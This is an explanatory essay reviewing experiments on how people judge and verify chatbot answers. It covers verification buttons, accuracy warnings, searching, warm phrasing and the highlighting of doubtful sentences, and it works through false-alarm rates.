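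McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd. The researchers, Liao and Sundar, think the conversational style made people less likely to see the chatbot as a mere machine that can't make subjective judgments. In an earlier conference version, they instead emphasised "social presence", the feeling of dealing with another person. The effect of the style is better established than either explanation, because the researchers controlled the style but not what people thought about machines.

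The researchers also gave each participant one of four versions of the chatbot:

- one with no way to check the answer;
- one with a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- one with an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer;
- one with a check button that people had to click before they could continue.

The icon alone did not lower trust. People who clicked the check button trusted the chatbot less and were less likely to accept the false claim. When the check was optional, nearly half of participants used it.

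### Did clicking cause the doubt?

The people who chose to click may already have doubted the answer. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections. Participants who were already sceptical of an answer were more likely to intend to verify it. Disclaimers and cited sources did not increase that intention, and highly credible sources reduced it. The experiment did not measure whether people actually checked.

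Prior doubt could make the button seem to lower trust when it has no effect. Suppose half the participants are doubtful and rate the answer 3 out of 7, while the other half are trusting and rate it 5. If only the doubtful ones click, it will look as if clicking lowered trust by two points. But the average for everyone who had the button will be 4, the same as in a comparable group without one.

The required check avoids this problem because everyone has to click, whether or not they already doubt the answer. If the whole group with the required check trusted the answer less than the group with no check, the check must have caused the difference. Liao and Sundar attribute the drop in credibility to acting on the check. McVerry reports the drop for people who clicked the "buttons", but does not separate the required one from the optional one. Even if the required check did lower trust, prior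 doubt could still have exaggerated the optional check's apparent effect.

A required check also reaches people who believe a false answer and see no reason to verify it. It is less clear whether the check would keep working over repeated use, because each participant saw only one answer. Someone who has to click a button for every answer may soon stop reading the result.

The experiment can't show whether the buttons helped people tell true answers from false ones, because every answer was false. A button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. In ordinary use, a check could also give the wrong result, which never happened in this experiment. If it reported no support for a true answer, a reader might reject that answer and doubt the chatbot's later ones. If it reported support for a false answer, the reader would probably be more confident in it than if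 they had never checked.

### A warning on every answer

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) included true answers, so the experiment can show whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions, one genuine, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. For a question about the sun's colour in space, the genuine answer was that it looks white. The subtle fabrication was that it looks pale violet, and the obvious one was that it looks neon green and that space agencies had kept the colour secret.

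Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
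| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered people's belief in both kinds of fabrication, but not in genuine answers that carried the same warning.

The warning had a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation in people's ratings of minor fabrications and 2% for major ones. Whether a fabrication was minor or major mattered much more. Without a warning, people rated minor fabrications 0.72 points higher than major ones, a difference more than four times as large as the warning's effect on minor fabrications.

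Nahar and colleagues also found that the warning raised the share of fabrications people detected from 25% to 32% for minor ones and from 48% to 57% for major ones. Even with the warning, people missed about two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 contain a minor fabrication. At these rates, readers would catch about 13 of the 50 without a warning and 16 with one. The benefit could be even smaller in ordinary use, because two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false. When nearly every answer is right, a permanent warning is nearly always a false alarm, and people may stop noticing it.

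Real fabrications may also be harder to detect than those in the study. The researchers asked the model to make things up, and the results often contained clues, such as the word "surprisingly" or talk of secret revelations. When participants explained why they judged answers false, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A false date such as "March 1870" offers few such clues.

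The warning also had little effect on what people did with the answers, except that they clicked "dislike" more often on fabrications. They clicked "like" and "share" about as often as people who saw no warning. Someone who shares a fabricated answer may pass it on to others without the warning.

### Why the warning worked and the icon did not

The two experiments gave people different tasks. Nahar and colleagues asked participants 18 times how accurate an answer was, so the participants were already looking for errors when they read the warning. Liao and Sundar's participants thought they were trying out a health assistant. A warning may help people who are already judging an answer's accuracy but not prompt others to start judging it. A sentence of text is also harder to overlook than a small icon.

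Chance may explain part of the difference, because Liao and Sundar's experiment could have missed a small effect of the icon. It had about 120 people for each version of the check, and each person saw one answer. Roughly 35% to 60% of the time, an experiment with groups that small would miss an effect the size of the one Nahar and colleagues found. The true rate is probably higher, because one rating per person is less precise than an average of six ratings.

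General warnings may not make people much more discerning. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested ways to protect readers from a misleading article written by AI. Warning readers about AI beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect, but correcting the misinformation reduced its influence.

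General warnings can also make people reject true statements. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. The videos made viewers more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

Information about a particular answer might work better than a general warning. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with indicators of the AI's confidence or its sources. The indicators influenced first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A misleading indicator could still have a lasting effect on anyone who never learns this. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw, and they disagreed about what an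 AI's "confidence" meant.

### A search button beside the chatbot

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether people check a chatbot's answers when a search button is right beside it. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's suggestion already on the screen. Each person saw three correct suggestions and three wrong ones. They could question the chatbot further, click the search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

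One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot suggested either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads malaria but doesn't eat people. Another was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants, which were studied later but in a study that became more famous.

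Participants continued to rely on the chatbot. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when its suggestion was right as when it was wrong.

Most people were consistent in whether they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 (27%) for only some. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 58% described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with another AI, but the gap suggests that people are less selective about checking than they think.

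Participants were no more likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. But they were somewhat more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website. The researchers conclude that existing trust determines who checks, but they measured trust after the six questions. Someone who had checked and found three errors would have had good reason to give chatbots a low trust rating, so part of the link may exist because checking lowered trust.

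The chatbot's answers included links to sources, but participants almost never used them, preferring to run their own searches. Of roughly 2,000 visits to ordinary web pages, only about 20 (1%) were to pages the chatbot had linked to.

The experiment may overstate how often people check in daily life. Most people who started the survey quit when asked to install the browser extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their searches. Even so, about a third of them never opened an ordinary website, whereas only 11% of the chatbot users in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they never verify answers.

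### Why searching did not make people more accurate

People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Searching may still help with other kinds of questions, because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict. They took the wrong options from common misleading search results, so someone who searched for confirmation of a wrong suggestion could easily find it. The researchers think many participants accepted the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

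Consulting another AI did predict higher accuracy, and the researchers suggest it as a way to verify answers. But although people who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools, not from the second answer.

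The benefit of knowing about AI was clearer. When the chatbot was wrong, people familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to find the right answer. They didn't check more often, so they were probably better at judging what they read.

People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. One participant wrote that the chatbot's answers "were mostly wrong", although only half were. The errors this person noticed seem to have damaged their trust in the rest. Another wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it". An error that someone like this doesn't notice gives them no reason to doubt the next answer.

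### "Amazing question!"

The same experiment gave half the participants a warm chatbot. Its suggestions had the same content as the neutral chatbot's but opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. When the suggestion was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

Warmth raised the odds of agreement by almost as much for right answers (1.9 times) as for wrong ones (2.1 times). The researchers describe this as an effect on wrong answers because the increase for right answers fell just short of statistical significance, but warmth more likely made people agree with the chatbot in general. That would help users whose chatbot is usually right, and it would harm them most on questions like these, where half the suggestions were wrong.

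This experiment alone is modest evidence. If warmth had no effect, the result for wrong answers would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers ran many such tests. Warmth also didn't clearly reduce the number of questions people got right. But the finding agrees with Liao and Sundar's result for conversational style, which makes it more believable.

Most people didn't seem to notice the effect. Only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and 4 of those 7 counted the warmth against the chatbot.

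### Marking the doubtful sentences

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't show readers which parts to doubt. Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) built *HILL*, an early tool that highlights suspect passages in ChatGPT's answers, and concluded from small user studies that it made people more cautious. Finding out whether highlighting also helps people get facts right would require a test with known answers.

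In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people each read 80 AI answers about the internal affairs of a fictional company and take a three-question quiz on each answer. Participants could open the company's documents and had five minutes per answer. The researchers had planted errors in many of the answers. In one about the company's computer networks, a planted sentence reversed the official policy and another announced a phase-out that the documents don't mention.

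GPT-5 chose which sentences to mark by comparing each one with the documents. Each participant saw 20 answers on each of four displays. One display had no marks, and another highlighted all suspect sentences in the same colour. A third used one colour for sentences that contradicted the documents and another for unsubstantiated ones. The last used the same two colours and added a short explanation of each mark. The times in the table exclude answers on which people ran out of time.

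| Display | Quiz accuracy | Times documents opened, per 20 answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% | 9.3 | 153 |
| One colour | 84.4% | 10.8 | 153 |
| Two colours | 87.5% | 12.3 | 162 |
| Two colours and explanations | 86.9% | 9.1 | 166 |

All three kinds of marking improved accuracy, mainly on questions about the planted errors. Accuracy rose from 70% without marks to 85% with two colours on questions about statements that contradicted the documents, but only from 90% to 93% on questions about sound statements. The differences among the three kinds of marking were too small to show which was best.

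Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, and they ranked the display with explanations highest. Yet the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on the quiz, so a designer who relied on users' opinions would probably add them without clear evidence that they improve accuracy.

Kamei and colleagues call this a gap between performance and perception, but people may have had good reasons for their preference. Some said that the explanations saved effort or let them answer immediately, and reading an explanation is a sensible substitute for opening the document if it quotes the right passage. People opened the documents about a quarter less often with explanations than with two colours alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak, and the explanations didn't save time. The ranking also doesn't show how much more useful people found one display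 than another.

### What false alarms and missed errors do

The marks in this experiment were unusually reliable. GPT-5 marked all 104 sentences that were bad according to the labels Kamei and colleagues had used to create the answers. It also marked 19 of the 501 sound sentences, a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. About 15% of all its marks were therefore false alarms. A detector would probably miss more errors in ordinary use, where nobody plants them and the relevant documents may not be available.

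Even a detector this good would produce mostly false alarms if errors were rare enough. The table shows the results for 1,000 sentences if the detector has the same false-alarm rate and still finds every error.

| Bad sentences per 1,000 | Correct marks | False alarms | Share of marks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 (as in the experiment) | 172 | 31 | 15% |
| 50 | 50 | 36 | 42% |
| 10 | 10 | 38 | 79% |

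As chatbots improve, the same detector will therefore seem to get worse. A reader who checks four marked statements and finds no errors may ignore the fifth, which could be the real error. Readers may also doubt sound statements that are marked, especially if they don't open the source.

Missed errors have the opposite effect, because a reader who sees marks on some sentences may assume that the others are safe. Suppose 50 sentences in 1,000 are bad and the detector finds only 40 of them. At the same false-alarm rate, it leaves 924 sentences unmarked, and 10 of those, about 1%, are bad. Unmarked sentences are safer than average here, so it is reasonable to trust them more, but a reader who checks only the marked sentences will miss those 10 errors.

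After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues had the same 12 people read another 20 answers with two-colour marks, and deliberately reversed the detector's judgments for 10 of them. Quiz accuracy was 90% on the other 10 answers but 79% on the reversed ones, about the same as with no marks, which suggests that wrong marks can cancel the benefit of highlighting.

This result is tentative because the two sets contained different answers, and one set may have been harder. Reversing the judgments also presumably produced both false alarms and missed errors, so it is unclear which did more harm. People had no clear tendency to open the documents more often when the marks were wrong, even though the researchers had told them that a mark was a cue, not proof of an error.

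Highlighting loses much of its advantage in a one-line answer, because marking the only sentence amounts to a warning about the whole answer. The mark could still be more useful than a notice on every answer, because it would show which answers to check. But if the detector missed an error, the reader would see an unmarked answer and have even less reason to check it.
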